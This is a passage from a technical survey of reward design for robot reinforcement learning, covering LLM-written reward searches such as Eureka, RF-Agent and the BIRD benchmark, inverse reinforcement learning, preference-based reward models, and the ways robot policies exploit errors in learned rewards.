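$Q$ reflects the best results found in the branch so far, $N$ is the number of times the program has visited the branch, and $v$ is the language model's estimate of how promising the branch's reward is. The weight $\lambda$ falls as the search goes on. Suppose the program has visited the parent 20 times. One branch has a scaled result of 0.9 after 12 visits, and another has 0.6 after two. Leaving out $v$, the branches score 1.26 and 1.47 with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the program explores the less-visited branch. With $\lambda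 = 0.1$ they score 0.97 and 0.77, so it chooses the branch with the better result.

Gao and colleagues compared the methods on a scale where training on the task metric itself scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. Over seven tasks, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 and Eureka 0.63 with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and 2.68 and 2.00 with the stronger GPT-4o.

The cabinet-opening task distorts these figures. On that task, the human reward scored 0.11 and the task metric 0.04, so each extra 0.07 counts as a whole point. Without it, RF-Agent leads by about 1.25 to 0.83 with the small model and 1.34 to 1.19 with the stronger one. The tree search seems to help a weak model considerably and a stronger one much less.

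Two later papers reran RF-Agent and Eureka as baselines for their own methods. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and similar training budgets. On the same seven tasks, RF-Agent scored 2.63 to Eureka's 2.14, but without the cabinet task Eureka scored 1.64 to RF-Agent's 1.49. On ten two-handed tasks, the average success rates were 65% for RF-Agent and 66% for Eureka. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran six of the seven tasks with another model. RF-Agent scored 2.15 to Eureka's 1.46, or 1.26 to 1.13 without the cabinet task. The advantage of tree search over Eureka's simple loop is therefore small and depends on the tasks.

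### Six methods under the same conditions

The best evidence on what makes a reward search work comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Its benchmark, BIRD, implements 14 published methods as settings of one shared program, so methods that select rewards in the same way use the same code to do it. This removes many accidental differences between implementations.

The BIRD paper compares six of the methods on 21 simulated tasks from four suites: Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), MuJoCo (mostly simple locomotion), Assistax (robots that help patients) and HumanoidBench. Every method used the same language model to write rewards and, within each suite, the same algorithm to train policies. Five of the six could train 40 policies per search, from eight candidates in each of five rounds, while CARD trained only four.

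REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where Reward Design Agent, which judges policies from video, did better. No other method consistently beat the rest. This version of REvolve had no human raters, so its lead can't come from human preferences.

The obvious explanation is that REvolve keeps many candidates alive, but another experiment in the paper does not support this. The team took 30 design choices, added each one to simpler methods (Eureka, CARD and Reward Design Agent, where it applied), and measured the change on nine tasks. Neither a larger population nor a pair of islands clearly helped. Only four choices did:

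- using the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

Feedback on individual reward terms, which mattered a lot in Eureka's own tests, is not on the list. The difference may be due to the tasks or to the language model, which was much newer than GPT-4. With only nine tasks, the experiment may also have been too small to detect modest benefits. Still, the result suggests that a feature that helped in one paper may not help elsewhere.

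Additional rounds brought diminishing returns. The team suspects this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. Liu and colleagues also found that Eureka improved early and then levelled off. Feedback still helps somewhat on difficult tasks. The BIRD team tried different ways of dividing 16 policy training runs between rounds, and the division made no difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On three of the harder tasks, using all 16 runs in a single round without feedback gave the worst results.

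Evidently many different rewards can train a good policy for the same task, and the search doesn't work by rediscovering the human one. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the rewards moved slightly further from the benchmark's dense reward, and being closer to it did not predict better performance. Ma and colleagues had likewise found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, even when they worked better.

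Since simple choices had done best, the team tried combining them, starting from Reward Design Agent and testing 24 variants on four Meta-World tasks. The last variant raised task success by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That variant and a version that ranks candidates by the benchmark's own signal were the top two methods across all 21 tasks, and also when the team left out the tasks used in development. Modest tuning therefore helped more than most of the published refinements.

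### Judging behaviour without a score

Eureka needs a program that computes the task metric. Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since anyone who could write a good measure of the behaviour could arguably write a good reward too. This objection is too strong for many tasks, because a success check is easy to write and a search that turns it into a dense reward is useful. It is more convincing for tasks like driving, where people recognise good behaviour but can't easily reduce it to a formula.

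REvolve's original version relies on people for these tasks. They watch pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, choose the better one, and tick boxes to show what was good or bad. The program turns their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and uses them in place of a task score. It adds the ticked comments to the prompt for the next round. Hazra and colleagues report that agents trained this way beat those trained with other methods at driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand.

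People can also notice problems that an existing metric misses. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic log with a person's description of what was wrong with a humanoid's running. The resulting robot ran a little more slowly than the one trained for the best score, but its gait was more stable and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

Watching clips from every candidate takes time, so *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to do it. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, watches videos of each policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains its scores. The search keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises it using the explanations. The agent still trains on a reward written in ordinary code, and the vision-language model only helps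 choose and revise that reward.

In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package there. Reward Design Agent also went wrong at first, with a robot that leaned on the package with its torso. The vision-language model pointed out the weak hand contact, and the next version of the code multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact that required both hands:

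$$r_{\text{push}} = r_{\text{forward}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

If either hand loses contact, its $c$ falls to zero and the robot gets no reward for pushing. The robot was delivering the package every time by the second round. Its score for following the instruction, rated from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

| | Instruction-following | Task success |
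|---|---|---|
| **12 tabletop tasks** | | |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Human dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| **4 humanoid tasks** | | |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human dense reward | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, adding a vision-language model's feedback on the robot's behavior to Eureka's numerical feedback helped little. On the humanoid tasks, it made a large difference to how the robot did the job, but not to how often it succeeded. The instruction-following ratings came from a second vision-language model from the same company, so the two models may make the same errors, and a policy selected using the first model's feedback could get inflated ratings from the second.

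### What people saw in the high-scoring policies

To check the scores against human judgement, two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 clips for how fully the robot had completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they did know the purpose of the study. Only 24 clips received completion ratings from both, so the study can reveal glaring failures but not measure how common they are.

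The clips included 67 policies for walking and crawling on HumanoidBench. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, the dense reward supplied with the task, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. That alone shows little about high scores, because almost every humanoid looked unnatural, with 70 of 73 ratings at the bottom of the scale. But the team also scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the nine. The fault is therefore in the reference reward, which barely distinguishes these movements from walking or crawling.

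In Assistax, a robot arm has to scratch an itch on a simulated patient. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

A person or vision-language model judging videos might also have missed this, because force is hard to see on video. Human ratings of completion correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, but at only 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The vision-language judge was about as accurate as the humans on poor policies, but on the best ones its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. Using such a judge to guide the search may make it hard to improve a policy that is already good. To protect the patient's arm, it would be simpler to have the program read the contact force from the simulator and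 reject any policy that exceeds a limit, though someone has to think of adding that limit.

### What the search leaves to people

In reward search, a language model writes the reward code, fixes crashes, sets the weights and uses the training logs to decide what to change. This programming used to take up much of the designer's time. On most benchmark tasks, the resulting rewards now perform at least as well as the human-written rewards they have been compared with.

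A person still has to state the task. The reward can only reflect requirements that the description includes or the language model guesses, and it can only use quantities the simulator provides. The BIRD team found inaccurate task descriptions even when working with established benchmarks.

Someone must also decide how to judge the behaviour, and check that the judge works. In the BIRD study, the vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the team discovered this only when people watched the clips. The benchmarks leave out part of this work, because on three of the four suites, the methods that used a score ranked their candidates by the reference reward, which an expert had already written. This is a reasonable way to compare searches, but a team with a new task would have no such reward. A search also tests its rewards on one learning algorithm, so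 it can overfit to that algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found that people do.

The price of automation is a large number of policy trainings:

| Search | Candidates and rounds | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, as published | 16 × 5, repeated five times | 400 |
| REvolve, as published | 16 × 7 | 112 |
| RF-Agent, as published | one growing tree | 80, or 512 on two-handed tasks |
| Reward Design Agent, as published | 4 × 5 or 8 × 5 | 20 or 40 |
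| Most methods in BIRD | 8 × 5 | 40 |
| CARD in BIRD | 1 × 4 | 4 |

Such a search is practical in fast simulators. Based on the totals in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an average search took about five hours on eight processor cores for Meta-World and about 24 hours on one high-end GPU for HumanoidBench, plus roughly 1.5 million language-model tokens. Hwangbo and colleagues' longest training run took eleven hours, and at that rate training 40 policies on a single machine would take 18 days. A search of this size would rarely be practical on a physical robot.

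Using fewer candidates saves money but can lower performance. On two test tasks, Lee and colleagues raised average success from 20% to 100% by increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight. In BIRD, CARD trained for about a tenth as many simulated steps as the other methods and did worse, though by less than the difference in training would suggest.

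## Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

A reward search needs a description of the task and a way to score the results. Some tasks are hard to describe and score, even though people can do them or can recognise when a robot does them well. For these tasks, a computer can fit a reward model to what people do or prefer.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour optimal. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what people optimise when they ride a bicycle. Most riders couldn't say, but they can easily demonstrate how to ride.

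Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards fit a known policy. If the demonstrator takes action $a^*$ in state $s$, no other action may promise a higher return:

$$Q_R(s, a^*) \ge Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the expected return under reward $R$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaving like the demonstrator. If the dynamics are known, the conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards, which a standard solver can handle.

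Too many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor walks straight to the goal, four cells away. This is optimal if the reward is 1 at the goal, 5 at the goal, or −1 for every step until arrival. It is also optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, because every behaviour then earns the same return.

Ng and Russell therefore added a tie-breaker that favours rewards that make the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. They also penalised large rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty leaves most states with a reward of zero. These rules exclude the all-zero reward, but they are only sensible guesses that nothing in the demonstrations supports.

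### Allowing for imperfect demonstrations

Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and sometimes no useful reward makes everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people choose better routes more often, but not always:

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f}}{Z}$$

The list $f$ contains the route's features, such as its miles of motorway and its number of left turns. The weights $\theta$ give the reward for one unit of each, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over routes have the same average features as the demonstrations. This one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out, so it adds no preference beyond what the averages require.

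Suppose two routes differ only in that one has an extra left turn, and drivers avoid that route on 80% of trips. The program starts with a weight of zero on left turns, so it predicts that drivers choose each route half the time and average 0.5 extra left turns per trip. The drivers actually average 0.2, so the program lowers the weight and compares again until the two averages match, at a weight of $-\ln 4 \approx -1.39$.

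Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The researchers described each route by 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. Potholes were not among them, so if a driver avoided a street because of its potholes, the model could only account for that choice through the features it had.

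The program also needed a road map, because at each update it had to work out how often drivers with the current weights would use every road. A robot learning to grasp has no such map. A later variant handles chance events more carefully, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

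### Using a classifier as the reward

Adversarial imitation works without a map, because it learns from samples of behaviour:

1. The agent makes some attempts with its current policy.
2. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the agent's. Its output $D$ is the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from a demonstration.
3. The agent trains on a reward computed from $D$, and the process repeats.

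A common choice of reward is

$$r = \log \frac{D}{1 - D}.$$

An action receives a reward of 1.39 if the classifier rates it 80% likely to be a demonstration, 0 if it rates it 50% likely, and −1.39 if it rates it 20% likely. The agent therefore gets feedback at every step without a handwritten formula for progress. The dynamics affect the demonstrator and the agent alike, so they cancel out of the comparison and don't need to be modeled. Escontrela and colleagues used a classifier of this kind to produce a dog-motion reward in place of 13 style terms.

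This reward changes as the agent improves. Once the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the optimal classifier outputs 50% everywhere and the reward is zero. That final reward would be useless for training a new agent from scratch.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to extract a permanent reward by building the classifier around a score with two parts:

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

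The $g$ term is meant to be the reward, and the rest is potential-based shaping. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that if training goes perfectly in an environment without randomness, the score converges to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes the action. The score then describes the demonstrator's behavior, which the demonstrations already showed. For example, an action chosen 90% of the time scores −0.11, and one chosen 10% of the time scores −2.30.

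The true reward can be separated out only if it depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the data cover a suitably connected set of states, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. Kang shows that the ambiguity returns if any one of these four conditions fails. All four rarely hold for robots, but a designer who only wants to copy the behaviour doesn't need them.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

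Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, for example with a robot whose body is nothing like a person's. Comparisons only require someone to recognise the better of two attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a loop that most later work follows:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records it.
2. The program shows a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
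3. A reward network trains to predict these answers.
4. The agent trains on the network's rewards, which changes its behaviour and supplies new clips.

The network outputs a reward $\hat r$ for each step, but the person judges whole clips. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking from paired comparisons, connects the two. Let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

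$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all the answers:

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

If the person picks the first clip, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose the predicted totals are 3.0 for the first clip and 2.0 for the second. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 73%. If the person does prefer it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and the update widens the gap between the totals slightly. If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and the update narrows the gap by about 2.7 times as much. With many similar pairs, the gap settles where the predicted chance matches the share of answers that favor the first clip. It would stay at 1.0 if people chose the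 first clip 73% of the time, and grow to 2.2 if they chose it 90% of the time.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two reward totals, so totals of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction as totals of 3 and 2. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the network's rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the agent.

The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is large, but tired people do. With a gap of 10, one mistaken click produces a loss of 10 and distorts the network. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted chance of a "wrong" answer never falls below 5% and its loss never exceeds 3.

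### Getting more from each answer

A robot can generate far more clips than anyone could watch, so the choice of pairs matters. If the reward network already predicts with confidence which clip a person will prefer, asking about that pair adds little information. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the ones for which the three networks' predictions differed most. The agent received the average of the three rewards.

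Disagreement between networks is a crude way to choose comparisons, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Networks can disagree about a strange clip that has little to do with the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) work out which features of the task a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and choose comparisons to clarify them. Each question comes with an explanation of what to look at. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat standard methods by up to 30.8% when there were few questions.

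Another way to reduce the number of comparisons needed is to start with a model already trained on other data. *UBP2* (2026) describes earlier methods that pretrain the reward model on similar tasks or use recorded data to teach it how the environment behaves. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on images and text to label most pairs, and passed only the uncertain ones to a more reliable judge. They also used the judge's answers to improve the labelling model. On several manipulation tasks, this matched or beat earlier methods with up to 80% fewer questions to the judge. The reduction reached 90% when they reused the improved model on further tasks.

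Savings like these may not hold with human teachers. *SPEAR* (2026) criticises the many systems and benchmarks in which the teacher is a script that reads the true reward. Unlike a person, the script never gets bored or misjudges a camera angle. It also requires someone to have already written the reward that the method is supposed to learn.

Richer answers can reduce the number of questions people need to answer. People can correct a robot's attempt, grade it from poor to excellent, or say how strongly they prefer one clip over another. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that corrections and grades speed up learning but require more thought from the person. Human time is therefore a better basis for comparing methods than the number of answers. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) used human time and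 found that, after 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better than one trained on sparse labels, even though each comparison took longer. However, comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety.

### What the designer still has to choose

A learned reward can depend only on what the network receives as input and what people can see when they judge. Christiano and colleagues dropped the standard penalty on strong motor torques from their simulated robot tasks because torques don't show up in a video. A team that cares about motor wear would have to write that penalty by hand.

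Simulators can also give the agent information about the task by accident, because they often end an episode when the robot falls. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings so that the agent would learn about the task only from people's answers.

**The model of human choice.** The formula above assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose reward depends on how close an arm is to a cube. The first clip shows an arm resting two centimetres from the cube, and the second shows an arm 30 centimetres away moving straight towards it. The first has the higher total, but many people would prefer the second because that arm is doing the right thing.

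In another model, people compare regret, which is how far a behaviour falls short of the best possible from its starting point. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), rewards are easier to identify under this model.

The wrong model of how people judge can still produce a useful reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) discusses the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward. The learned reward is then equivalent to the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one available. In the corridor, these are exactly the rewards that an ideal potential would produce. They make learning easy, but they depend on which action is best in this corridor, so they may mislead an agent in a different one.

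Both models assume that preferences are consistent. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) objects that they often aren't, citing a person who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but dislikes a fast, silent robot because it is startling. This preference is a problem only for a reward that scores speed and silence separately, and a network that scores them together could learn it. No reward can fit a real cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a person's judgement depends on what happened earlier, the network also needs that history, and *SPLC* (2026) points to models that provide it.

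Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward network more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. This length suited robots better than some video games, where a second or two can be hard to interpret.

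Ziebart's method stops training when the policy's feature averages match those of the demonstrations, and adversarial imitation can stop when the classifier does no better than guessing. For comparisons, a natural test of when to stop is how well the network predicts answers it hasn't trained on. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers from each network to test this.

A good score on this test only covers the kinds of behaviour that people have already judged. When the researchers collected all their answers at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, producing endless rallies. They therefore kept asking questions throughout training, roughly halving the number per step each time the number of steps doubled. How long to continue is still a judgement based on the budget and how the agent behaves.

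### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who has written an imperfect reward doesn't have to throw it away. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that the designer tested the reward in some training environment and chose one that worked well there. With $\tilde R$ for the written reward and $R^*$ for the true one:

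$$P(\tilde R \mid R^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{true return of the behaviour that } \tilde R \text{ produces in training}\right]\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to the formula to compute a probability for each possible true reward.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests it on maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and forgets about lava. Every possible reward for lava produces the same behaviour on those maps, so the written reward carries no information about lava. The robot's estimate of the reward for lava therefore remains very uncertain, while its estimates for dirt and grass become more precise.

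The robot then has to act on that uncertainty. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. A five-step route crosses one square of lava, and a nine-step detour avoids it. The robot considers three possible values for lava:

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 11 |
| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 25 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

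A robot that maximises the average reward drives into the lava, just as it would if it took a value of zero literally, while one that maximises the worst-case reward takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the worst case. On test maps with 5% lava, their robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when their robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per square.

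Both robots did worse when the reward was based on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot did worse because its inference became harder. It had to find a weighted sum of the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain those weights were. A cautious robot will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about the uncertain cases. Their experiments used small grids, simulated designers and rewards that were weighted sums, and the inference requires solving planning problems. The method shows how to get more out of a flawed reward, but it isn't yet practical for a model-free robot.

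### Turning success labels into a dense reward

The denser reward with which Tsao and colleagues halved the training time of a pretrained robot policy is called Success Visitation Matching. Its classifier estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from a successful episode, and $D$ enters the reward much as in adversarial imitation:

$$r = r_{\text{success}} + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\left(\log\frac{D}{1-D}\right)$$

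The clip limits the bonus to between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose the robot moves its gripper over a bowl at a certain moment in 40% of successes and 10% of failures. The ratio is 4, so the bonus is $1.39\lambda$ unless the clip reduces it. The agent uses its own successes instead of demonstrations, and adds each new success to the examples it follows.

Tsao and colleagues proved that this bonus doesn't change the best policy if the dynamics are deterministic. In that case, an action that once led to success can do so again. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a risky action that worked once by luck could wrongly receive a bonus. The proof also uses exact counts of what happened at each time step, while the experiments used one neural classifier for all steps, so the proof supports the method but doesn't fully apply to it as tested.

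The method still did well on 16 simulated kitchen tasks, where its final success rate was consistently above 80% with two different learning algorithms. On three tasks that involved moving objects from a counter to a cabinet, it quickly reached about 90%, while none of the alternatives improved the policy at all. One of the alternatives used only the successes from before training as its positive examples, which suggests that adding new successes matters. Failures also help, since the agent learned more slowly when the researchers replaced some of the failures in the classifier's data with successes.

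In one test, however, with 200 demonstrations and a policy trained from scratch, the method did no better than GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation method that ignored the success labels. Tsao and colleagues suspect that the two classifiers were trained on nearly the same data, since the new policy failed every time at first. Success labels therefore seem most useful when the agent already succeeds sometimes and demonstrations are scarce.

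### What more data cannot settle

Collecting more data reduces random error, but some questions about the reward would remain open even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays unknown |
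|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations that favour better actions, with errors | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with errors | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards the agent can never reach |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with errors | Rewards for impossible events |
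| Comparisons of clips, without errors | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the sign and order of the rewards |

"With errors" means that the judge's mistakes follow the assumed formula and become rarer as the gap in reward between the two options grows. The frequency of mistakes therefore indicates the size of the gap. A judge who never made mistakes would rank a safe drive above staying parked and staying parked above a crash whether the crash was worth −1 or −1,000, so the rankings alone wouldn't show how bad the crash was.

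Comparisons are little help in setting the reward for disasters. Under the formula, people would choose a crash worth −10 over staying parked about once in 22,000 answers, and a crash worth −1,000 essentially never. No realistic set of comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two values. It would be easier to ask people which crash rate they would accept, since preferences between gambles determine the rewards up to scale and shaping.

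Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot determine a constant added to the reward for every step, because it changes both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. The constant matters if a fall ends the episode. A walking robot that earns 0.5 per step should stay upright, but subtracting 1 from each step's reward means it should fall over at once. The constant does not affect which behavior is best when all episodes have the same length, and comparing clips of different lengths can determine it.

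The table also holds only if people notice everything they care about. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate what people value from what they pay attention to and what they choose by default. If nobody objects to a gripper scraping the tabletop, they may not mind or may not have seen it. More answers of the same kind or a larger network won't help, but pointing out the scrape and asking again might.

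Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will work in the environment where the data came from. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they analyzed are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The main exception is error-free comparisons when the environment involves chance. However, these results concern the optimal policy, and two rewards with the same optimal policy can still differ greatly in how fast an agent learns from them.

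Changing the environment is riskier. Suppose a gripper squeezes a cube, holds it half the time and drops it otherwise, and the attempt then ends. The true reward is 1 for holding and 0 for dropping, an average of 0.5. A reward of −1 for holding and 2 for dropping has the same average, so demonstrations can't distinguish the two. If better finger pads then let the gripper hold the cube 90% of the time, the average true reward for squeezing rises to 0.9, while the average under the other reward falls to −0.7. A robot trained on that other reward would learn not to squeeze. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever the dynamics change, as they do when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world.

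The example requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action. Comparing clips of a held cube and a dropped one would teach a reward model to score those two outcomes differently, but it would not teach the model how to value events that never occurred during training.

A designer can narrow the possibilities by fixing some rewards in advance. Economists who study when a bus company replaces its engines treat the cost of a new engine as known. Kang shows that knowing one reward in every state is enough to determine all the others from behaviour, if the dynamics and the discount factor are also known. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead proposes keeping every reward that fits the data and choosing robustly among them. Skalse and colleagues recommend combining kinds of data that each leave different aspects of the reward undetermined,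 or collecting data in several environments. For the gripper, using several environments would mean recording demonstrations with both sets of finger pads.

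## Finding the errors in a learned reward

A designer can read a hand-written reward and question each term. A learned reward is a network with thousands or billions of weights, so reading it reveals little. Testing it on held-back human judgements only checks it on behaviour similar to that in the training data. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the network scores highest. If the network scores too highly some behaviour that the data barely covered, the policy will tend to find that behaviour.

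### A good test score and a useless policy

Suppose a reward model scores camera images of an arm that has to lift a cube. On rare occasions the gripper blocks the camera, and the model mistakes the view for a very good lift:

| What the arm does | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the cube | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts the cube | 29.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks the camera | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

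The average squared error is $0.001 \times 2^2 = 0.004$. In a test on random pairs of attempts, about one pair in 500 compares an attempt where the camera is blocked with one where it isn't, so the model gets more than 99% of comparisons right. But the policy that maximises the learned reward blocks the camera every time and never lifts the cube.

The true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is called regret. Fluri and colleagues (2025) established the general point, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, sum up in a line: low prediction error need not imply low regret. A bound from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, helps to explain why:

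$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D(R, \hat R)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the true reward $R$ and the learned reward $\hat R$, measured on a chosen set of behaviour. $K$ depends on how well that set covers what the optimal policies do. If one of those policies does something 50 times as often as it appears in the set, $K$ has to be at least 50. In the example, blocking the camera makes up 0.1% of the data and 100% of the optimised policy's attempts, so $K$ is at least 1,000 and a small $D$ guarantees almost nothing. Lowering $K$ would require data in which the trained policy's behaviour is more common, and that behaviour is hard to know before training. More data of the same kind would not lower it.

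### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure under conditions favorable to reward learning. They used three simulated tasks with known true rewards: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. They generated good and bad attempts by adding varying amounts of random noise to an expert policy, then used the true reward to make 52,326 error-free comparisons between them. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons, tested it on new pairs, and used it to train a policy for a million steps.

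| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

On every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so the learning algorithm was not at fault for finding the bad policy.

In the feeding task, the reward model used a signed difference where it should have used a distance. Let $y$ be the number of centimetres between the spoon and the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The right reward is $-|y|$. Most recorded attempts came from the front, where $-y$ and $-|y|$ are equal, and the model learned something close to $-y$. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the right reward is −10 but the learned one is about +10, which is higher than at the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards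 the back of the patient's head.

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the data, rewards were slightly higher when the joints moved fast, and the reward model learned this correlation. The arm spun far faster than in any recorded attempt, so the model's small error produced a large reward.

Tien and colleagues then looked for what makes such errors more likely. Removing inputs that had nothing to do with the reaching task, such as joint speeds, improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed. This didn't help with the feeding task, where the true reward depended on the misused input.

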